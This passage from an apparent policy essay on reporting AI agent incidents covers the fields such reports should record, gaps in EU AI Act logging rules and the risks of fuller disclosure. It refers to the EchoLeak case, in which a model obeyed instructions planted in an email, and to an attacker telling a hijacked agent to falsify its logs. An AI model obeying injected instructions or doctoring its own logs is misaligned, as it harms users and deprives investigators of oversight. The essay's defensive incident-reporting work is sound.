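| Identity and delegation | The agent used the user's mail token, at the user's request |
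| Trust boundaries | The operator treated incoming mail as untrusted but let the agent write to anyone |
| Other agents involved | None, or every message between them |

The difference between the autonomy an agent was allowed and the autonomy it used matters because of the confirmation problem. If a person clicked "approve", investigators should record that in the report, ideally along with what the request displayed.

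Current reporting schemes omit much of this information. Public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, as Ezell and colleagues point out. The public record on EchoLeak explains the attack but not why the model obeyed the email. To find out, investigators would need the model's reasoning, the intermediate prompts and the history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, from December 2027 at the earliest. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the Act doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, and six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. The Act's duty to report serious incidents also applies only once there is harm, so a provider wouldn't have to report a hijacked agent that hadn't yet caused any.

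Fuller reports also carry risks. An attacker could target a company so that a mandatory report reveals its secrets, or tell a hijacked agent to falsify its logs. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and keeping the full ones for investigators who ask. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, where some events must be reported but the rules remove names from the reports and protect the people who file them from punishment.
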